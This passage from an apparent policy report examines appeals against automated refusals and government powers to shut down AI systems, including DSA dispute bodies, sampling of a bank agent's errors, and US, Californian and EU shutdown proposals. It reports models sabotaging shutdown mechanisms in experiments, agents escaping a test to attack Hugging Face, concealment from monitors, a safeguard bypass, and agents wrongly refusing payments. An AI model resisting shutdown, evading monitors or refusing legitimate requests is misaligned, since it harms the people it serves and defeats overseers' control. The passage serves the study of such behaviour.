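Article 21 adds an outside reviewer. The user can take the dispute to any certified dispute settlement body, without giving up the right to go to court. A national regulator certifies each body for up to five years and must revoke the certificate if the body no longer meets the conditions. The Prighter text lists these conditions:

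- The body is independent of platforms and users, including financially.
- It has expertise in the kind of content or rules in dispute.
- It pays its members in a way that does not depend on the outcome.
- It works quickly, under clear and public rules of procedure.

If the user wins, the platform pays the dispute settlement body's fees. Users pay nothing or a nominal amount, and those who lose do not have to cover the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. CTU's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a guide from the Czech regulator, gives the deadline for a decision as 90 days, or 180 in complex cases. The decision binds neither side, but both must engage with the body in good faith.

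Such a body is well protected from the platform, which can neither appoint nor dismiss it. But it relies on the platform to supply the disputed content and act on the result, which limits what it can see and order. It may also have an incentive to favor users, because they choose which body hears their dispute and could bring more cases to one that often sides with them.

The other main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A blocked rent payment that puts someone's home at risk might well qualify, but a blocked payment for a video game probably wouldn't. The right doesn't cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit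 consent. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must still at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The human who intervenes can be the bank's own employee.

### AI refusals that these rules do not reach

Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, which store information for their users and share it with the public. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope and definitions* notes that sharing within a closed group, such as a school, usually does not make a service a platform. A chatbot that declines to answer a private question has not removed anything a user published, so its refusal would normally fall outside these articles. The bank's refusal of a payment would too. If a social network used the same AI model to remove posts, its users could complain and go to a dispute body.

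Article 22 of the GDPR covers more kinds of service but fewer kinds of harm. It protects only people, so a supplier firm whose payment the bank blocks cannot rely on it. A security researcher whom a chatbot refuses to help with a piece of code would struggle to show the legal or similarly significant effect it requires. Many agent halts also have no such effect on an identifiable person.

Most people blocked by an AI company's safety classifier therefore have to rely on whatever the company offers. Blocked users of Fable 5 got an answer from a weaker model. Only a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers had access to the less restricted Mythos 5.

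Trusted access of this kind helps when a defender and an attacker might ask the same question about a software flaw. It also saves work, because the company checks a person once instead of reviewing each refusal. But it doesn't help a student or an independent researcher outside the group, and it doesn't settle whether the classifier was wrong to block them. The company that set up the classifier also decides who may bypass it, so this is still self-confirmation by the operator.

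An AI company could agree to let an outside body hear appeals and check whether a chatbot's refusal was consistent with the company's published usage policy. The European dispute bodies already do similar work, since platforms made 99 per cent of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The outside body would need to see the user's request, which might be private, and it could not always explain its ruling in full without showing others how to get past the classifier.

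### How often dispute bodies overturn platforms

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The centre, one of the certified bodies, examined the content in 2,907 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of them, or 59 per cent. The rate was 52 per cent for content a platform had removed and 63 per cent for reported content it had left up. It was 35 per cent for suspended accounts, based on fewer than 150 cases.

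*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports that another body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded proceedings, and in 72.1 per cent of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that it is useful. The European Commission's figure is 52 per cent for disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that the bodies closed in the first half of 2025.

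These figures do not show that platforms get more than half of their decisions wrong. The figures differ partly because each body counts cases it could not examine in its own way. Appeals Centre Europe decided 7,378 further disputes for the user by default because it never received the content, and including them would raise its rate from 59 to 88 per cent. These default decisions are evidence of poor cooperation by platforms, but not of bad moderation.

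The people who appeal also differ from those who don't. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 customers the bank wrongly refuses each day appeal, along with 80 of the 9,000 it rightly refuses. A perfect reviewer would overturn 120 of the 200 appeals, or 60 per cent, although the agent was wrong in only 10 per cent of its refusals. The other 880 wrong refusals would never reach the reviewer. If the 80 rightly refused customers stopped appealing, the overturn rate would rise to 100 per cent even though the agent hadn't changed.

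Organised groups can shift the overturn rate further. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed more than 1,000 disputes from three civil society organisations about content left online, and it overturned the platform's decision in 68 per cent of them. Groups that specialise in hate speech are presumably good at recognising posts that break the rules.

Platforms can also affect the result through what they hand over. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but in the vast majority the platforms could not or would not provide the content behind the suspension. If they mostly supplied files that supported their decisions, the 35 per cent figure would be too low. Nobody has shown that they did this, and in some cases they told the centre they could not find the content.

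The reversal rate is lower in platforms' own reviews. The European Commission reports that since the Act first applied, platforms have reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, so platforms often judge their own first decisions to have been wrong. The difference in rates cannot show how lenient platforms are towards themselves, because the disputes that go to an outside body are a different and far smaller group.

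Overturned decisions are still useful for finding faults. Appeals Centre Europe overturned platforms' decisions in 70 per cent of the cases it reviewed where reported hate speech had been left online, but in 31 per cent of those about misinformation. The bank could sort its overturned refusals in the same way. If many involved payments to new landlords, it would know to look for a fault there.

An appeals system can also deal with failures to stop something. The Act lets people who reported a post challenge the platform's decision not to remove it, and such cases made up 39 per cent of the centre's eligible disputes. A fraud victim could similarly challenge a decision by the bank's agent to let a payment through.

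### Whether a successful appeal changes anything

A user can win a dispute and get nothing, because the platform doesn't have to comply. According to Eder and colleagues, in 64.9 per cent of cases platforms' final handling of the content matched what User Rights recommended. The figure was close to 90 per cent at TikTok but around 13 per cent at Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe still does not receive consistent data on what platforms do with its decisions.

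Appeals also take time. The centre needed 65 days on average, and in March 2026 it received nine times as many eligible disputes as in April 2025. A two-month wait may be tolerable for someone who wants a photograph restored, but a tenant could lose her home in that time.

User Rights first sends the complaint to the platform and invites it to reconsider. In 35.8 per cent of completed cases, the platform corrected its decision at that stage. If the same share of the bank's appeals ended that way, without taking any of the reviewers' time, the reviewers' daily work would fall from 50 hours to about 32. The bank's rate may differ, since more than half of the cases ended early at one platform and only about 2 per cent did at another.

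### What a random sample adds

A random sample includes refusals that nobody has challenged, so it can show how often the agent is wrong overall. If 1 per cent of all refusals were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random cases would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5 per cent

If reviewers check 300 random refusals and find no errors, the bank can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 cases without an error. The limit for a sample of 300 is nearly the same whether there are 10,000 refusals in total or ten million.

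The bank's agent would fail this test, because one in ten of its refusals is wrong and a sample of 300 would contain about 30 errors. Finding 30 would put the true error rate between about 7 and 14 per cent, which is precise enough to show that the agent needs repair. Reviewing the sample would take 75 hours of work a month.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong refusal they see. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the rate is below about 2 per cent. Reviewers therefore need records from outside the agent. The sample must also come from a single version of the agent, because last month's results may not hold for the version the bank installed yesterday. Someone other than the bank should draw the sample, so that the bank cannot leave out awkward cases.

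A low overall rate can hide a serious problem in a small group. If payments to new landlords make up 1 per cent of refusals, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them, too few to judge. The bank would need a separate sample of that group. It should also sample payments the agent allowed, since a sample of refusals cannot reveal missed fraud.

Even an error rate of just under 1 per cent would mean almost 100 wrong refusals a day. Customers still need a way to appeal, because few of those wrongly refused would be in the sample.

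### Human approval before a grave refusal

Appeals and sample reviews happen after the agent has refused, which can be too late for someone who needed food or shelter that day. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a stricter rule for software that helps distribute humanitarian aid. The system "may build a queue for human review", but it may not reject anyone on its own. It ranks households and plans how to spend the budget. A person sets the weight of each criterion, can veto the system's proposals, and makes the decision.

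Nowak accepts a role for software in these decisions. Development aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1 per cent in real terms in 2025, and he argues that nobody could set priorities by hand on the scale now needed. But he also cites a programme in Togo that used mobile phone data to find the poorest households and missed 53 per cent of those eligible in its rural evaluation. If such a system could reject people by itself, many of its mistakes would leave families with nothing.

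The EU AI Act supports part of this approach. It classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential assistance, and it requires effective human oversight of them. Nowak notes that this provision clearly covers an aid charity only when the charity acts on behalf of a public authority. He adopts the obligations anyway, but warns that human oversight is no guarantee. He trained his model on a synthetic population and compared its scores with data from four household surveys, but neither tests how the rule works when people apply for aid.

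The rule also has a gap. If there is money for 1,000 households and the system puts a family in place 5,000, the family gets no aid even though nobody has rejected it. To close the gap, people would have to examine some cases at the bottom of the queue as well as those at the top, and tell families when their place is too low to receive aid.

The bank could apply the same rule to its most serious refusals, such as those of rent and wages. With 100 of these a day, it would need three or four reviewers. The bank should define serious refusals in advance by type of payment, because an agent that decided for itself which ones were serious could keep its mistakes from reaching the reviewers. A tenant's rent also goes unpaid while it waits for a reviewer, just as if it had been refused. The bank would therefore need to set a time limit for review that ends before the rent is due, and let her appeal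 as soon as that limit passes.

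## Government orders to shut down an AI system, and their review

A government order to shut down the AI model behind the bank's agent stops the model for every organisation that uses it. By comparison, when the agent wrongly refuses a rent payment, it harms one tenant, who can appeal. Shutdown orders are rare, so a reviewer could examine every one. But an order usually takes effect before anyone can check it, and the government that gave it may also decide when to lift it.

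### Four questions about any power to stop

Perez compares stopping powers in different industries by asking four questions:

1. What can people technically stop, how quickly, and with what side effects?
2. Who may stop it, under what conditions and over whose objections?
3. What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
4. Whose knowledge counts when people start, check or dispute a stop?

He calls these technical affordances, interruption authority, epistemic triggers and epistemic standing. Evidence and knowledge are separate questions, because a rule could allow a train to be stopped for smoke without settling whether a passenger's word is enough to establish that there is smoke.

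Passengers on British trains can use the alarm to report a problem anywhere, but they can stop the train themselves only at a platform. Pulling the alarm there applies the brakes. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop immediately or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

This arrangement depends on somebody answering the alarm. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked, but nobody had told the passengers. An authority that takes reports about dangerous AI systems would similarly need to acknowledge each report, or the people reporting may act on their own.

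Perez thinks AI agents are harder to stop than trains. The developer, the organisation using the agent and the company supplying the computers can each stop only part of the system. They also hold different pieces of the evidence, and a capable agent might alter that evidence or resist being stopped.

### What stopped harmful AI systems in the past

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. He used 80 of them to develop his coding rules, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify the other 1,400. He settled their disagreements under written rules and personally decided the disputed cases involving agents or physical harm. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

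Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80 per cent. The table shows what happened in the other 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A decision by a company or other private organisation | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider that cut it off | 34 | 14% |
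| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Built-in cut-offs, the nearest thing to a kill switch, were the rarest kind of stop. Agencies and courts together stopped 99 systems, about 8 per cent of all incidents. For example, California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

Perez also classified what was missing when nobody stopped the system. In 340 incidents, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal authority to stop it or compel someone else to (506 incidents), or nobody had built the necessary technology (126).

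| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Share where authority was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The split also depends on how independently the system acts. Legal authority was the missing element in 87 per cent of these incidents when the system was not an agent, but in only 14 per cent when it was. This suggests that a new power to order shutdowns would do little about agents unless companies also had to build the means to carry them out. But only 35 of the incidents involved agents. Technology was the missing element in 30 of them, and only six of those 30 involved software agents, while most of the others involved vehicles or robots.

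The finding that most gaps are a lack of legal authority depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez classified harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, although he also recorded that reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible. Reclassifying all 236 informational cases as technical gaps would reduce the share of legal gaps from 80 to 43 per cent. That is an extreme change, but it shows that the general finding is less secure than the contrast between physical and other harms.

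The AI coders are another weakness. They agreed on what stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents and on whether a stop was feasible in 60 per cent. Perez's chance-corrected scores imply that chance alone would have produced about 63 per cent agreement on the first question and 41 per cent on the second. Agreed answers can also be wrong, since Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which his coders agreed, choosing mainly difficult ones, and changed the coding of five.

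It is also hard to say what counts as a stop. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol, and the mall withdrew its robots within days. Because the harm was already over, Perez does not count the withdrawal as a stop. Yet he does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, although a car had already killed a pedestrian.

A stop that quietly prevents harm is unlikely to reach the database, so the 80 per cent figure probably exaggerates how often people fail to stop AI systems in general. The database is better evidence of how stops happen, which is mostly through institutions, than of how often they happen.

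Those institutions have little AI law to work with. Few of the legal instruments Perez surveyed contain binding requirements for stopping a system, and no American instrument written for AI gives anyone the power to halt one that is running.

### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government therefore used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026. Perez's four questions show why the order led to a dispute.

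The shutdown was quick but imprecise. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, and the company could do so only by cutting off everyone's access.

The Commerce Department cited national-security powers for the directive, but the directive is unpublished and its legal basis has not been stated. An executive order on advanced AI, signed a week earlier, expressly did not authorise mandatory government approval of new models, and Perez concludes that the order gave the directive no legal basis.

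The two sides also disagreed about whether the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was enough to justify withdrawing it. Because no finding was published, outsiders could not weigh the danger against the drawbacks of withdrawal, and no published procedure assigned a third party to decide whose assessment was better.

The restart was more orderly. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide 19 days after the order. Perez notes that the government restored access in steps, based on evidence. But the government was also judging whether its own order was still necessary. It may have judged correctly, but nobody had to explain publicly why Fable 5 needed to be unavailable for 19 days, or why defenders could not have kept using Mythos 5 throughout.

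### The AI Kill Switch Act

US representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a dedicated power to shut down AI systems in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), introduced in the House on July 23, 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026). The act would initially cover companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop.

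1. The company must already be able to stop the system from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down completely.
2. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. If the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, the Secretary may order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown.
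3. The company carries out the order, saves the model's weights and activity data, notifies users as far as practicable, and confirms that it has complied. The department then verifies this through an audit, an inspection or similar means.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. The Secretary has five days to answer, and if no answer comes, the request fails.
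5. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, if it files within 60 days.

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
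- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last item is very broad. An agent told to tidy a customer's inbox might start unsubscribing her from newsletters, which could count as pursuing an unintended goal. A shutdown order would still have to be proportionate, but a narrower trigger would leave less room for argument.

Other parts of the list are too narrow. Incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing do not count, although the July attack on Hugging Face began in a test. The department could argue that the exception ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but it would be safer for Congress to write that limit into the text. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that the sponsors proposed the bill in light of the attack, but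 the text Lieu released is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

The bill would probably not have covered the June order either. Nairametrics reports that Lieu also cited Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a reason for the bill, but the discovery of a way to bypass a model's safeguards is not on the list unless it leads to one of the four incidents. A government that wanted to withdraw a model because of such a bypass would still have to use export controls or some other power, and the company would not get the bill's appeal rights.

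The bill also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for a restart. By comparison, when the Federal Aviation Administration let the Boeing 737 MAX return to service in 2020, it specified the corrective work each aircraft needed before flying again. Under the bill, a company could repair its system and still not know what it had to prove, or to whom, before restarting it.

A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. That would be ruinous for a company at the $500 million threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year takes in over $20 million a day, so it might find it cheaper to pay for a while than to stop. The government could also sue for a court order.

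### The other federal bills

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers of advanced AI to install a kill switch but let the companies decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to speed the bill through the Senate in September, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul feared that an open-ended requirement would cover search engines and medical software, and suggested that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* adds that Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill of the same name on September 24.

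Such a law would address the lack of technology that Perez found in cases of physical harm, but it would leave the company both to stop its system and to confirm that it had stopped. The company also has to know that its system is causing harm. By Perez's account, OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents were behind the July attack on Hugging Face, and a shutdown button would have been of little use until then.

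The Frontier Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan with four others, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The Secretary could act before anyone died, and the power would cover development as well as products already in use. But a prediction of catastrophe is harder to test than a finding that something has happened, so an independent reviewer would be more important. The bill would also let the government license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and their reports could supply some of the evidence.

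Congress had enacted none of these bills by early October, according to Perez. In November, California's governor was still describing the lack of federal AI rules as a vacuum. Any bill that does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California's proposed emergency power

California's panel of experts recommended in November that state officials be able to order an immediate emergency shutdown of an AI system. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. That condition would give the people who know the system best the first chance to act, and a refusal is fairly easy to prove from correspondence. But a company might agree to act and then do too little, or take so long that the danger grows. The law would need to treat a missed deadline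 as a refusal.

The panel also recommended that developers of large AI systems show that they can shut those systems down, and that companies report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. The federal AI Kill Switch Act would also allow 15 days. If a company took that long, the government might learn of an incident only after it had become much harder to contain.

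The panel's report covers only catastrophic risk. California law defines this as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage through a cyberattack or an autonomous system. The bank's faulty payment agent would normally fall well below that threshold, even if it delayed thousands of rent payments.

California officials do not yet have this power. Legislators could propose new bills from December 7, according to Jefferson Public Radio, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority". Legislators could avoid several problems with the June order by requiring officials to choose the least restrictive measure that contains the danger. For example, if a model is dangerous only when it can run code, officials could order the company to remove that ability and leave the rest of the model available.

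An immediate shutdown also calls for prompt judicial review and a later inquiry. The court would decide whether the order should continue. The inquiry would have more time and could examine what officials knew, whether they acted too early or too late, and whether the company had hidden anything. It should take place even if officials lift the order within days, since a short wrongful shutdown might otherwise never be reviewed.

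### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for stopping a high-risk system between two organisations. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that supplies the system) must ensure that a person can halt it safely. Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation that uses it) must suspend its use when there is "reason to consider" that it presents a risk. The stop function is effective only if the provider builds it and the deployer uses it.

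The suspension duty leaves the first decision to an interested party. If the bank's agent were a high-risk system, the bank would have to decide whether its own agent was too risky to keep running. Because the duty refers to a "reason", others can argue later that the bank should have suspended the agent, but Perez notes that neither duty determines what happens when a stop comes too late or turns out to be wrong.

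These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate, and a provider that ignores the request risks a fine. The Act as adopted in 2024 set this power to start on August 2, 2026. Companies can challenge Commission decisions in the EU's courts, but under general EU law a decision stays in force unless the court suspends it.

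| Power | Who orders the stop | What they must show | Does the stop continue during review? | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 directive | US Commerce Department | Unclear, because the legal basis is unstated | It continued until the government restored access | In practice, the government |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | That a covered incident has occurred | Yes | The same Secretary, and a federal appeals court |
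| AI Emergency Button Act (bill, as Kennedy describes it) | The company | Left to the company | Left to the company | The company |
| California's proposal | State officials | That the company refuses to contain a dangerous system | Would depend on the bill | Would depend on the bill |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet in force) | The organisation using the system | Reason to think it presents a risk | Not specified | Not specified |
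| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | Yes, unless a court suspends it | EU courts |

### Stopping at more than one point

These powers all work only if someone can stop the system, which is not certain with agents. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97 per cent of runs. Most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions instead of the user's message. The newer models that Biyani and colleagues tested obeyed most requests to stop, but a government order should not depend on the model's obedience.

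A model cannot act alone. When a bank's AI agent "sends" a payment, the model only produces a request, and an ordinary program that holds the bank's login details carries it out. Perez points out that people can stop this program by ordinary means, such as revoking its login details or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes.

He therefore proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where this is possible. For the bank's agent, the developer could switch off the model, the bank could revoke the agent's access to accounts, and the payment network could reject its requests. If one of these stops failed, another might still work.

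Perez also wants a public authority to have emergency power over infrastructure, such as the cloud services on which AI systems run. This would help when a company cannot or will not stop its own system. European courts did something similar when they made Google remove certain search results about individuals. One order to a company that controls access can replace orders to many websites. But a cloud provider may not know what a customer's program is doing, so a hasty cut-off could also stop a hospital's records system or another unrelated service. The authority should have to identify the account or machines it wants disconnected.

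Each added way to shut down an AI system also gives attackers another target. In 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers responsible for bringing the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Anyone who builds a remote shutdown for AI systems has to protect it at least as well as the systems themselves, and must check that an order is genuine before obeying it.

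Perez's third proposal would give supervisory authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence on which a stop depends. In July, Hugging Face had evidence of the attack and OpenAI had evidence of where it came from. An authority with access to both might have connected them sooner. The same right would help whoever reviews an order later, since a court that sees only the government's file cannot tell what the government missed. Evaluators now embedded at AI companies get their access through contracts, which the companies can refuse to renew.

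These measures reduce the risk that nobody can stop a dangerous system, but some shutdowns will still fail or cause harm. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants. Shutting down the agent does not restore the water supply, so the country also needs a fallback that does not depend on AI.

Most organisations seem unprepared for a sudden shutdown. ITPro quotes Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, who warns that a shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight if officials acted too aggressively or without clear standards. The same article reports a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 per cent lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Both companies sell security products, so they benefit from concern about the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the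 Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move users to a backup or an earlier version. Being able to move users would also make review fairer, because a reviewer would be under less pressure to lift a justified stop just to restore essential services.

### Political motives

A government can misuse a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes or to help a rival. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. Secrecy makes this worry worse. Nothing in Perez's account of the June order shows that the government acted from political motives, but without a published finding, the government could not easily prove otherwise.

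Politics can also prevent a justified shutdown. In September President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. An official serving a president with that view might hesitate to order a shutdown even with good evidence. California's leaders may have the opposite incentive. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Governor Gavin Newsom, who promoted the state's shutdown proposal, is widely expected to run for president. His possible candidacy is a reason to require evidence for each shutdown order. It does not discredit the proposal, which outside experts drew up.

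Letting companies control shutdowns, as Kennedy suggests, would keep politicians out of the decision but leave it to people with a commercial stake. Limiting the government's power to order shutdowns would be better. The law could list the grounds for an order, apply them equally to every company, and require officials to publish a finding, with a confidential annex if necessary. The AI Kill Switch Act would do part of this by requiring the Secretary to explain each order in a report to Congress. But it sets no deadline for the report, and it exempts companies' non-public information from public-records laws.

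Appeals against orders don't address political reluctance to issue them. The law could give an independent evaluator or another agency the right to request an order, and require the Secretary to give written reasons for refusing. Congress or a court could then review the refusal.

### Review by someone other than the regulator

The first appeal under the AI Kill Switch Act has the same problem as the bank's second check, because the Secretary who gave the order also reconsiders it. Reversing it would mean admitting a mistake that may have cost a company millions. The appeal still has some value, since the company may have found new evidence in the 48 hours after the order. But the order stands automatically if the Secretary does nothing for five days, so the Secretary need not even read the company's argument.

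Other US laws give the agency that issues an order less power to confirm it, as Perez shows. A workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the workplace; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to do it. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue an order itself when going to court first is impracticable, but the order lasts no more than 60 days. In aviation, a separate board can decide within days whether an emergency order should apply immediately.

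The Clean Air Act is a better model for AI than the workplace rule, because an AI agent could do great damage while a court is still arranging a hearing. But its 60-day limit is too long, since the June order ended after 19 days and the government would never have had to justify it. An AI shutdown order could lapse after ten days unless a court or an independent board extended it. The government would then have to seek that extension, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act the company has to go to court while the order continues indefinitely.

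A lapse date could be dangerous if the order expired only because the court was slow. The law could let the order continue until the court ruled, if the government had filed its evidence on time. It could also require the court to rule on the extension within a few days and leave the full case for later.

### Whether courts can do the job

Courts can be slow. A dispute over whether LinkedIn could block another company from collecting data on its website lasted more than five years. But courts can also issue temporary orders quickly, as US judges have done to help investigators disrupt networks of hijacked computers. The AI Kill Switch Act gives a company 60 days to file its case but sets no deadline for the court's decision, so the company could win long after its customers had left.

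Perez thinks courts and agencies are least able to deal with a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act. This is a good reason to let officials or companies stop a system before a court has approved the shutdown. It does not weaken the case for review afterwards, when the system is no longer running and the main drawback of taking a few more days is the delay itself.

Lack of expertise is a more serious difficulty. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered a photo company, Everalbum, to delete facial-recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The order relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them, because outsiders cannot easily confirm that no copies remain. Perez argues that an agency may learn to verify such claims through continuing supervision, but a court that issues a single order may lack the access or knowledge to do so. A court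 reviewing an AI shutdown would therefore need its own technical advisers, with access to both the company's systems and the government's evidence.

However, judges can answer some important questions about a shutdown order with little knowledge of AI. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, the US Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. A district court blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. A judge could similarly ask whether an order against all of a company's models relied on evidence about only one of them, or whether officials had considered a narrower measure.

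The drilling case also shows how a government can avoid a court's order. The department withdrew the ban and issued a second one with the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling because the injunction applied only to the first ban. A law on AI shutdowns should therefore prevent officials from repeating an order that a court has lifted unless they have new evidence.

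Even a successful challenge to a shutdown order may come too late to undo the damage. After the ban on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, rigs left, deepwater permits fell by about 71 per cent, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, although the ban was not necessarily the only cause. An AI company's customers could also move to a rival during a long shutdown and never return, so the first independent ruling needs to come within days, even if the full case takes months.
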